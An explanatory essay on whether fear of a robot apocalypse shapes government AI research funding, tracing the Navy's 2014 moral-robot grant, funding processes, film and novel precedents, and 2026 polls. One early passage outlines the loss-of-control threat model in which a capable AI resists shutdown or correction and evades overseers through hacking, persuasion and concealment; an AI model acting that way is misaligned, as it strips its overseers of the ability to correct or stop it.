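# Public Fear of a Robot Apocalypse and Government Research Funding

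## What is the fear, and how do governments decide which research to fund?

"Robot apocalypse" is a popular name for the idea that machines will turn on humanity and destroy or subjugate it. *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (Tucker, 2014) reported in May 2014 that the US Office of Naval Research would give university researchers $7.5 million over five years to study how robots might tell right from wrong. Softpedia, a technology news site, wrote that the military was trying to prevent anything like Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Did such fear influence the Navy's decision, or did journalists add it afterwards? The same question applies to much of the later public spending on AI, and answering it requires specifying which fear people mean and who decides what to fund.

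### Three different fears

The phrase "fear of a robot apocalypse" covers three separate fears. Each has its own AI-risk narrative, an account of what could go wrong with AI, who or what would cause it, and what people should do about it.

In fiction, machines acquire a will of their own, come to see people as enemies and attack. Skynet, for example, starts a nuclear war when frightened generals try to take it offline. In *Gaming the Robot Revolution* (2009), Peter Singer, a security scholar who wrote a book on military robots, gave four conditions for a robot uprising. The machines would need a survival instinct or a will to power. They would need to be more intelligent than people but have no empathy or ethics. They would have to fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without help, and people would have to have lost every fail-safe. Singer doubted all four. Armies buy robots so that a roadside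 bomb destroys a machine instead of a soldier, and a survival instinct would defeat that purpose. The Global Hawk drone could fly 3,000 miles and land by itself, but people had to refuel it. He also gave the obvious counterargument that a superintelligent machine would find a way around each barrier.

A funder who takes the fear of a robot rebellion literally has very little research to pay for. Singer could point to "social robotics", a field that tries to give machines something like empathy, and to fail-safes, which engineers would want anyway.

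People can fear autonomous weapons without believing that machines have minds. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action (campaigners say "killer robot"). The fear is that such weapons will kill people whom a soldier would have spared, and that nobody will be held responsible. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Killer Robots Learn to Follow the Rules of War?* gives the example of a robot that blows up a village by mistake, for which the blame might fall on the commander, the programmer or no one. The relevant research includes tests of sensors and target recognition, controls that let a person intervene, and what defence officials call assurance, which is evidence that a system will behave as specified. Some roboticists go further and try to build the rules of war into the machine. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, who began such work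 in 2006 with a Defense Department grant, wants constraints that let a robot refuse in certain circumstances, according to the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*. Many campaigners want measures that research cannot provide. The groups in Government Technology's *Navy Works on Teaching Robots How to Behave* call for human control over all weapons and for a treaty.

The fear of losing control of a capable AI system is the least like the films. The argument is roughly that developers give a system a goal, or train one into it, and get it slightly wrong. The system is good at planning. It would fail at almost any goal if someone switched it off or rewrote it, so its best plan may include preventing people from doing either. If it is also better than its overseers at hacking, persuasion and concealment, they may lose control of it, meaning they can no longer correct or stop it. At its worst,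 loss of control becomes an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

This argument requires neither malice nor the built-in survival instinct that Singer thought so unlikely, because resistance to shutdown would follow from the goal. Every step is open to dispute, especially the step from having a reason to resist to actually resisting and succeeding. Relevant research includes alignment research (making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend), methods for inspecting what a system has learned, and tests of whether it accepts shutdown.

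Work that eases one of these fears can make another worse. Arkin's robot that can refuse orders reassures people who worry about unlawful killing, but people who worry about loss of control want a machine that never refuses an order to stop. The Navy's grantees ended up working on both problems. The project page for Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots* lists a 2015 paper on how robots might appropriately reject directives and a 2017 paper on value alignment. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from a headline about Skynet which problem the money funded.

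### How money reaches a research project

The American process starts at least a year before agencies spend the money. Each agency proposes a budget, and two White House offices, the Office of Management and Budget and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, tell the agencies what the president wants. Boston University's *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025) describes their memorandum for fiscal year 2027, which came out in September 2025, about a year before that fiscal year began. The president then sends Congress a budget request.

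The administration's budget request is only a proposal. Congress decides the funding through appropriations, the money that a legislature has approved, and it spreads research across 9 of its 12 regular spending bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025). There is no single research budget, since most of the money supports the missions of individual agencies. Appropriations can differ greatly from requests. According to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, the administration requested $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation for fiscal 2026 and Congress enacted more than twice that, $8.75 billion; for fiscal 2027 the administration again requested about $4.0 billion.

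Congress also budgets for research in broad categories, and the subjects are chosen at lower levels. The Navy's share of the programme behind grants like the moral-robot one falls within a single budget line, planned at about $113 million for fiscal 2014. A project that costs $1.5 million a year is little more than 1 per cent of that, so it is hard to imagine legislators considering it on its own.

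Governments decide which research to fund largely through the solicitation, a published call that states what research a funder will pay for. In 2012 the Army, Navy and Air Force research offices issued a joint call for the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, a long-running programme of basic research by teams from several disciplines. The Office of Naval Research's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative* lists 23 topics, including rare-element substitutes and underwater noise, and the last is "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition". Each topic had at least one "topic chief", and for moral cognition this was Paul Bello, the officer who later oversaw the 2014 grant.

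Applicants first sent a white paper of at most four pages, by 9 October 2012. About two weeks later, the topic chief informally encouraged or discouraged a full proposal and could suggest changes to a team's membership. Full proposals followed in December, and a panel of experts judged them on merit. Across the 16 Army and Navy topics, the Department of Defense (2013) received 193 white papers and 43 full proposals and announced 15 awards worth $105 million, or roughly one award for every thirteen white papers. The winners' funding still depended on later appropriations and satisfactory progress.

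The 2014 grant very probably came out of this call. Bello's name is on both the grant and the call, and the call's ceiling of $1.5 million a year for five years matches the grant's total of $7.5 million. The following year's competition, described in the Department of Defense's *DOD to Award $167 Million in Research Funding* (2014), had no topic on moral reasoning. The department made two awards on one quantum topic and none on another, which shows that publishing a topic did not commit it to a set number of awards.

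A single official can have a good deal of influence over a research agenda, the set of questions that a funder has decided to pay for, though how much depends on the institution. The Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, uses both expert panels and programme officers who know their fields and stay in touch with applicants. On its *Machine Learning Reasoning and Intelligence* page, the office invites proposals on topics including planning for teams of autonomous agents. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the United States set up in 1958 after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, gives individual officials the most discretion. Its programme managers serve for a few years, devise a programme, and largely choose who carries it out.

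The National Science Foundation relies more on review by outside scientists. It is a major funder of university computer science, and the 1950 act that created it lists national defence among its purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and standards. The House Science Committee (2026) describes its mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness, though politicians also give it safety tasks. The department's AI testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

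In Britain, the legislature has fewer chances to intervene. The Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years at a time, and Parliament almost always approves them unchanged. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology passes most of its research money to UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body for the research councils, which rely on peer review. The department also funds the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which follows DARPA in relying on individual programme directors, and houses the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

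### What "shaping" research can mean

The claim that fear shapes research can mean any of five things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

1. More money in total. The evidence has to be appropriations over several years, set beside a field that has no frightening story attached. If spending on AI safety and spending on quantum sensors both doubled, fear explains little.
2. A different choice of topics within the same total. Successive solicitations from one office would show this, especially if an official explained the change when it happened.
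3. New institutions. Founding documents and testimony can show why a government created a body, but the body's later budget and output matter too. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the American testing centre in November 2026 as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.
4. Conditions attached to grants. The subject stays the same, but researchers must add safety tests, say, or an ethics review. The terms of the call or the award would show it. Ordinary conditions can look similar: the 2012 call required every applicant to describe the potential impact on military capabilities, which has nothing to do with fear.
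5. New labels for old work. Here one has to compare the tasks before and after the change of name.

Counting programmes with "safety" in the title would exaggerate the growth of safety work when the word is in fashion and exaggerate its decline when it is not. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and NIST later dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's industry consortium. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium kept some of its previous work and that its new task groups cover risks and impacts as well as chemical and biological security.

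The Navy grant is a convenient case for testing the different kinds of evidence because Reason's *Tearful Terminator?* made a specific claim about its motive. The article described the research as an attempt to quiet a growing number of warnings about killer robots. It drew on Tucker's report, but Tucker had written only that success might calm public anger over armed drones, so Reason seems to have presented a possible effect of the research as its purpose.

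The solicitation does not support the claim. Its examples are casualty evacuation and shipboard damage control, and it contains nothing about machines that turn on people. This is fairly weak evidence, since an official who had Skynet in mind would be unlikely to mention it in a call for basic research. Testimony is slightly more useful. Bello told Tucker that researchers were trying to catch up on the ethics and law of self-driving cars, and that the military did not want to be "caught similarly flat-footed". That is a worry about machines, though a much milder one than in the films. Bello was also responsible for the decision and was explaining it to a journalist afterwards.

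The Navy chose its topic before the United Nations meeting on killer robots in Geneva, though journalists naturally linked the two because reports of the grant appeared in the same month. White papers were due in October 2012, six months before the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions published a report that warned of lethal autonomous robots, so neither the meeting nor the report can have prompted the choice. Some people were already worried by then, since Singer's article dates from 2009 and Arkin's first grant from 2006. But timing can almost never establish a cause, even when it can rule one out. A claim of documented influence needs at least a decision-maker who cites the fear at the time and a subsequent change in money or topics.

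The same call listed a topic on memory and sleep just before moral cognition. Both topics had a ceiling of $1.5 million a year for five years and a limit of six funded faculty members. Sleep research doesn't evoke fears of an apocalypse, so the Navy offered no extra money for the more frightening subject. This comparison doesn't explain why the Navy included moral cognition at all. Internal documents, such as drafts of the call and the arguments made for including the topic, are most likely to explain that decision.

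## Have frightening stories changed what governments fund?

Unlike the official who chose the Navy's topic, some decision-makers have said which story worried them. Four American cases have left enough evidence to test whether a story changed funding. They involve a film about a hacker, a novel about a home-made virus, two films about a comet and an asteroid on course for Earth, and the fear of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they overrun the planet. In every case somebody was worried about the danger before the story came out, so it is hard to tell what the story added.

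### *WarGames* and the first directive on hacking

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. In the film, a teenager breaks into a computer at the American missile command, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. At a White House meeting, which MEL Magazine dates to 8 June, Reagan retold the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think", according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018).

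Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984, according to Smarter MSP, a trade blog. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) describes it as the first White House policy directive on hacking and quotes its call for "a comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's telecommunications and computers.

Vessey had passed the president's question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham, a former NSA analyst, became the main author of the directive, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016). It put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including those of businesses and private citizens. Latham and his colleagues already knew about the danger. Some scientists had worried about it since the first days of the ARPAnet, the forerunner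 of the internet, and American intelligence was already exploiting similar security holes in Russia and China, as FindLaw notes. I think the film probably affected when the White House acted, while the NSA's own people largely decided what it did.

Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving a spy agency authority over Americans' computers and got a law passed that overrode the directive, according to Kaplan. Lawmakers also watched clips of *WarGames* at hearings on hacking and passed an anti-hacking law that eventually grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to New America.

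The evidence is weaker than the number of retellings suggests, because most of them, including the one from West Point's Modern War Institute, repeat Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* and don't independently confirm its account. NSDD-145 assigned responsibilities but did not appropriate money, so it is evidence about institutions more than about research budgets. Reagan also asked about the film's teenager rather than the artificial intelligence that nearly starts a world war.

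### *The Cobra Event* and biodefence

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, a scientist makes a lethal engineered virus in his New York apartment. President Bill Clinton read it, called several advisory meetings, and ordered classified assessments and simulation exercises, according to a 2013 article quoted on Slashdot, a technology discussion site. According to the article, those deliberations led to a fourfold rise in spending on biodefence preparedness, to more than $400 million a year by the end of his presidency.

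Funding followed quickly after a group of experts briefed Clinton in 1998. He was impressed enough to send them on to senior defence and health officials. In May, some Washington officials told the Washington Post that the speed of the response surprised them, and on 21 October Clinton signed a budget with about $51 million for stockpiling medicines and vaccines, according to TIME. MIT Technology Review describes the administration's wider request, for $300 million, as covering antibiotic stockpiles, vaccine research, and training for state and local authorities, so only part of it was for research.

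Real attacks are the obvious rival explanation. MIRA Safety's *How The Cobra Event Changed American Pandemic Response* notes that the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and that two Americans bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City a month later. Clinton issued orders on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction from 1994 onwards, and the novel cannot explain those issued before it was published. A history published by ABC-CLIO says only that he "perhaps" based the orders on his reading, and it names both the novel and Laurie Garrett's *The Coming Plague*.

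The novel therefore explains the haste of 1998 better than it explains why a biodefence policy existed. The evidence that it affected spending is still stronger than the evidence for *WarGames*, because Clinton requested money and Congress approved a sum within months. But the experts' briefing came after the book and before the request, and nobody can say how much Clinton would have requested after the briefing alone.

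The request also drew an early complaint that fear distorts priorities. The critic in MIT Technology Review blamed "merchants of fear" and compared Ebola's roughly 25 deaths a year with 3 million from tuberculosis and perhaps 2.7 million from malaria in 1997. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because past deaths are a poor guide to a deliberate attack that has not yet happened. Taken too far, however, that argument would justify spending any amount. The figures also don't show that the $300 million would otherwise have gone to tuberculosis or malaria, which is the evidence needed to establish crowding out.

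### The impact films and NASA's search

The evidence that a story changed a budget is weakest for the two impact films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. *Deep Impact* had been out for less than two weeks and *Armageddon* was about to open when a House subcommittee questioned NASA on 21 May 1998. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* mentioned the films and the hearing together that day. But *Asteroids* (1998), a summary of the hearing, records NASA's Carl Pilcher testifying that the agency had already doubled its budget for finding near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets that pass close to Earth, to $3 million. That left little time for *Deep Impact* to have influenced the increase.

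Other events are more likely explanations for the asteroid funding than the films. In 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left Earth-sized holes in its atmosphere. In 1995 a panel of astronomers recommended cataloguing 90 per cent of near-Earth objects larger than one kilometre within a decade, and NASA adopted the target. In March 1998 astronomers warned that an asteroid might pass within 40,000 kilometres of Earth in 2028, then corrected the distance to 950,000 kilometres within a day. Representative George Brown had been pressing the government about the asteroid threat for years. The comet fits the dates better than the films do, and it was also evidence that such collisions still happen, but the sequence alone doesn't prove that it changed the funding.

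The asteroid search received little money while the films were at their most popular. NASA was spending about $1 million a year less than the 1995 panel had advised, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Dana Rohrabacher, the subcommittee's chairman, complained that NASA could find $50 million for the vice president's project to transmit pictures of Earth, but not a few million dollars for asteroids. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory put the shortfall at between a third and a half. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* reports that Congress made the 90 per cent target a legal requirement in 1998, so the films may have helped to strengthen an existing goal.

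A legal target did not guarantee the money to meet it. A 2005 act of Congress, named after Brown, required NASA to find 90 per cent of objects larger than 140 metres within 15 years, and the agency has fallen far behind, according to Payload. In 2007 a NASA official told lawmakers that the agency could not do more "given the constrained resources", according to AFP's *NASA pressed to avert catastrophic Deep Impact* (2007). By 2022 NASA's planetary defence office was receiving around $150 million a year, according to Popular Science, but that was so long after 1998 that it is hard to credit to two summer films. Even a real scare offers funding limited protection. Soon after astronomers briefly gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a notable chance of hitting Earth, the Trump administration proposed a 47 per cent cut to the NASA science programmes that include planetary defence, according to Live Science's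 *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*.

### Grey goo and the nanotechnology act

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired magazine that intelligent, self-copying robots too small to see, built with the help of nanotechnology, could make humans an endangered species. Similar robots are the villains of Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002. Lawmakers had noticed both works. The official charter for a hearing on 9 April 2003, printed in the House Science Committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), lists them as background but adds that many experts considered Joy's predictions science fiction.

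Eight months later, the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law. It authorised about $3.7 billion for five civilian agencies over four years, though Congress still had to appropriate the money. The act also required a research programme on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the possible development of "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Representative Brad Sherman had proposed an amendment on "non-human intelligence", according to SpaceNews. The act ordered a study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly, with self-replicating machines first on the list of subjects, and provided for a centre to study the technology's effects on society.

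That was a change in the choice of topics. In fiscal 2001 the National Science Foundation had invited proposals on the social implications of nanotechnology, received few, and funded none, according to the charter. Public fear deserves some of the credit for the change, but concern about how that fear might hurt industry may deserve more. The National Academy of Sciences warned in 2002 that the nuclear and genetically modified food industries had ignored public concerns and suffered for it. Philip Bond, a senior Commerce Department official, raised the same concern six days after the president signed the act: "As a business proposition we must identify legitimate ethical and societal issues". Some of the demand also predates *Prey*. In March 2001 a National Science Foundation workshop recommended social research at nanotechnology centres.

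Foreign competition is a simpler explanation for the main budget. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, report that federal nanotechnology funding rose from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004, as officials and business leaders worried about Japan, Europe and China. Fear of grey goo neither caused nor stopped that rise. But the House Science Committee voted down an amendment that would have reserved at least 5 per cent of the programme's money for social research, or about $184 million over four years on the sums finally authorised.

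Fisher and Mahajan offer two readings of the clause on superhuman AI. Congress may have wanted a sensible precaution against an unlikely but very serious danger, or it may have made an empty concession to worries it considered irrational. The missing 5 per cent favours the second reading. But the White House science adviser, John Marburger, called the provisions "heavy machinery" and took them as a sign of extraordinary congressional interest.

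Fear may also have pushed funders away from the work that people feared. The House bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Eric Drexler's idea of using molecular machines to build products. The final act instead ordered a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, which researchers had already demonstrated. *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Rawstern, 2003) collects the complaints. In it, Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, recounts how the group's leaders told Senator John McCain's staff that the House version contained a troublesome section.

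The lobbying and the new wording are documented, but the motive is in dispute. Tinker's stated reason was commercial, that the government should favour technologies with a market in the next 15 years or so. The chemist Richard Smalley, a leading spokesman for the federal programme, thought Drexler's machines were impossible, which was reason enough to drop the study for anyone who agreed with him. Drexler thought Smalley's position was itself an effort to distance the field "from fears that might threaten funding". Drexler was not neutral, since his own line of work had lost out. But his colleague Christine Peterson had warned the House Science Committee in April 2003 that fear of self-replication was "spilling over" onto near-term research, so the industry did have a reason to distance itself from that fear.

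Congress kept a study of how to handle self-replicating machines responsibly and removed the one that might have shown whether anyone could build them. Legislators still praised the act by talking about building things "atom by atom", which The New Atlantis identifies as a description of molecular manufacturing. The effect of this change on funding is less clear. Drexler complained that federal programmes already excluded his approach, so the act took away a study and perhaps some legitimacy, but no existing grants.

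### How a story reaches a budget

The quickest way for a frightening story to affect government funding is for a leader to see the film or read the book and ask officials whether it could happen. Reagan and Clinton both did this, and neither had to wait for an agency to draft a solicitation. The outcome then depends heavily on who receives the question. Reagan's question went to a man with close ties to the NSA, and the answer gave the NSA more power.

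Experts can also use a story to explain a problem they already knew about and to find an audience for an existing proposal. In that case, the same proposal should appear at an earlier date than the story. The asteroid search clearly fits this pattern, because its 90 per cent target is three years older than the films. In such cases, the story might bring a decision forward or win it more votes, but it explains little about what was decided.

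An agency may instead fund research to reassure critics, as Bond's remark suggests for nanotechnology. Armed forces facing the campaign against killer robots have had a similar incentive. Research funded for this reason can still be good, but it is worth checking whether its findings can change the main programme and whether anyone has set aside money to act on them.

A private donor can also fund research before the government does, as has happened in AI safety. None of the four precedents is a clear example of this. The closest is a group of science-fiction writers and aerospace professionals who met at the novelist Larry Niven's home soon after Reagan's election. New America reports that Reagan took language from the group's papers for the 1983 speech that launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles on which the government spent billions. The group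 gave the government ideas, but a donor can also give it trained researchers and early results.

### Visions that outlast a single story

All these routes begin with a particular book, film or warning. Scholars who study science and technology often look at something broader, the sociotechnical imaginary, which is a shared vision of the future that institutions adopt and that guides decisions about technology. Sheila Jasanoff defines imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". The novel *Prey* doesn't meet that definition, but a plan for American leadership in nanotechnology, backed by a law and a coordination office, comes much closer. Because the definition requires a desirable future, a robot apocalypse would count only as the disaster that such a future avoids.

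In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach examine the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments present AI as inevitable and disruptive but its consequences as uncertain, which gives leaders a reason to step in and announce a national path. The paths differ with each country's politics, economy and culture. Governments then commit large sums to these paths, which helps bring about the future they described as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach call this a "performative lock-in". Once a government has paid for laboratories and made promises, it needs returns on the investment, and changing course becomes expensive.

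Frightening stories could plausibly change what governments fund, but they don't always do so. Support for the Strategic Defense Initiative had collapsed by the 1990s despite the billions already spent. A strategy document can show what a government promised and chose to fund, but not what it would have spent without the frightening stories, perhaps simply because its rivals were spending.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos with different visions of AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, wants an international "off switch" for AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen wants markets to accelerate AI development. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms such as discrimination, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. The paper compares the manifestos on four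 dimensions: the future each hopes for or fears, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and its view of how much power people have to change course.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy, and that such narratives narrow the range of policies that governments consider. The first claim depends on a definition of determinism so broad that it covers almost any warning that something will happen unless people act. The Distributed AI Research Institute says that people can reshape or reject AI, yet Oldenburg and Papyshev count it as deterministic because it expects injustice to continue if nobody resists.

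To support the claim about policy, they cite examples such as President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the amount of computation behind a model (10^26 operations) as a trigger for regulation. Their example of UK AISI's research agenda fits less well. They describe the agenda as pluralistic because it covers misuse, bias and the resilience of society as well as loss of control, so it shows little narrowing.

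This design cannot measure an effect on funding. It uses one text for each group, contains no budget data, and does not compare any funder's choices before and after a narrative spread. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and they suggest interviewing the people involved. Interviews would help, but officials would be explaining their decisions after the fact, as Bello was when he talked about the Navy's grant.

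## How afraid is the public, and do films cause it?

Reagan and Clinton took a story straight to their officials. People who say Hollywood drives AI policy often have a slower route in mind, in which films frighten the public and the public pressures politicians. For that to happen, people have to fear roughly what the films show, partly because of the films. Polls can measure the fear, but experiments are better at identifying its cause, because people who already distrust machines may choose different films.

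### What Americans feared in late 2026

American pollsters asked about the end of humanity at least four times in September and October 2026, and the results depend heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In another poll two weeks earlier, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). This seems to be the Politico poll behind Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). When ABC News, the Washington Post and the pollster Ipsos offered a stronger answer in October, a "high risk" of human extinction, only 33 per cent chose it, according to The Pulse of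 NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could reasonably be concerned and call the risk moderate, but would probably not call it high. Most Americans take the possibility seriously and a minority think the risk is large, so "terrified" overstates the public's fear.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* repeats a question from 2023. Over three years, concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. Films are a poor explanation for this difference, because *The Terminator* was already almost 40 years old in 2023 and both groups have seen it. Party politics is a likelier explanation, since President Trump has called warnings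 about AI a "hoax" while technology executives have been issuing them. But two polls three years apart don't show when or why liberals changed their minds.

When pollsters list other dangers alongside extinction, people rate the others higher. In the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Fifty-four per cent expected more economic inequality. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, similarly concluded from his university's poll that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

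In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). No AI fear had reached the top ten before. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, before the public warnings of that September.

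Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), presented on 8 October, reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. In the poll, 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. "Under human control" could mean preventing a machine takeover or having a person make the decision on a loan. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), another September poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

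The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a respondent who mixed these worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* himself and said that people relate to it, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. A journalist could quote him as evidence that Hollywood frightens voters, even though a pollster who asked for his top concern would record unemployment.

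*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, were a major factor for more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterms, but that the economy and democracy ranked higher in the exit poll. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in NBC's exit poll also gave weight to "AI and data centers", but that phrase combines two subjects. Earlier CBS polling traced opposition to local data centres to their effect on the environment and resources. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter AI rules, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important driver of the vote. None of this shows how many people voted out of fear of extinction.

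The people polled also mostly want regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A government could meet that demand without funding new research, although somebody would have to work out how to test the systems.

### Does the phrase "killer robot" frighten people?

Ed Finn argued in the New York Times that stories about killer robots are dangerous because they influence decisions about real AI systems. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter had just tested a version of this claim, and they summarised their results for Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research.

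Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, varying the wording and order of the questions. Some respondents read about "killer robots" and others read about the same weapons in neutral language. The researchers also asked everyone which hit films and television series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered this before giving an opinion on the weapons, so that they had science fiction in mind, and half answered it afterwards.

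Neither the campaigners' label nor a reminder of the films had a significant effect on opposition to the weapons in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, and even more so when the film questions came first. Only the most devoted viewers showed this pattern. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, most gave moral or tactical reasons and few mentioned science fiction.

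The result for devoted viewers is the easiest to over-interpret, because Young and Carpenter randomly assigned the label and the order of questions but could not randomly assign how many films people had seen over their lives. Heavy viewers may differ in other ways that make them wary of autonomous weapons. In surveys about other technologies, such as gene editing and even AI, heavy viewers of science fiction are often more favourable than average, so the genre does not simply make people afraid of machines. The stronger reaction after a reminder is better evidence that films matter, because the order of questions was random, but it comes from a small part of the sample.

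Almost every American adult had encountered the idea of a murderous robot long before the survey, so an experiment of this kind can show whether one more mention adds to the fear, but not whether decades of films created it. Young and Carpenter's results do undermine the accusation that campaigners produce public opposition by choosing a scary name, because people dislike the weapon about as much when the description is dull.

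### Horowitz against Carpenter

Other information might affect opinion more than the name does. Carpenter and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued about this in 2016. The dispute began with Human Rights Watch's appeal to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war under which states should consult the "dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty settles a question. In a 2013 survey, Carpenter had asked Americans only how they felt about autonomous weapons and why. About 55 per cent were opposed, and so was a majority of the military personnel in the sample.

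Horowitz repeated a version of her question and got a similar answer from people who received no further information. Of these, 48 per cent were opposed, 38 per cent were in favour and the rest were unsure. Other respondents were given a military scenario, and those who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives were less opposed. He concluded that opposition depends on context and that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

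Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva. Leading questions, she wrote, can get almost any answer, so the best measure of opinion is what people say without prompting. She also thought the scenarios one-sided. Horowitz had tested the benefits of the weapons but not civilian deaths or malfunctions, which people in her own survey had raised unprompted. Her deeper complaint was that a conscience is supposed to hold out against expediency. If some people accept torture once a survey assures them that it will stop a bomb, that doesn't show that they have no moral objection to torture. (She also wrote that 50 per cent stayed opposed after reading the scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with a baseline of 48 per cent and a fall in opposition.)

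Horowitz replied that he had measured how easily opinion changes, and had not claimed to measure the public conscience directly. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their first answer may not be a settled view. In any real debate, politicians and campaigners will frame the issue for them. He denied that the design was biased, since some respondents read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out a scenario in which they were less effective, because Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed. An unprompted question is also flawed, because someone who dislikes all weapons will object to autonomous ones too.

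Carpenter seems right about the law, since people dropping their objections when told a weapon is necessary is weak evidence of what they think is moral. Horowitz's measure is more useful for predicting politics, and therefore budgets, because a defence ministry that wants money for autonomous weapons will say the weapons would save troops' lives. Both sets of results also suggest that a sentence about military usefulness changes opinion more than the words "killer robot" do.

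### Accidents, blame and dignity

A later paper, *Algorithmic Aversion?* by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, avoids the flaw Horowitz identified in simple questions. Its experiment made people choose between two weapons, so a general dislike of weapons could not decide the answer. In June 2022 the researchers asked 999 US citizens to imagine a United Nations operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone flown remotely by a human pilot or one whose software picks the target. Either drone might kill civilians by mistake.

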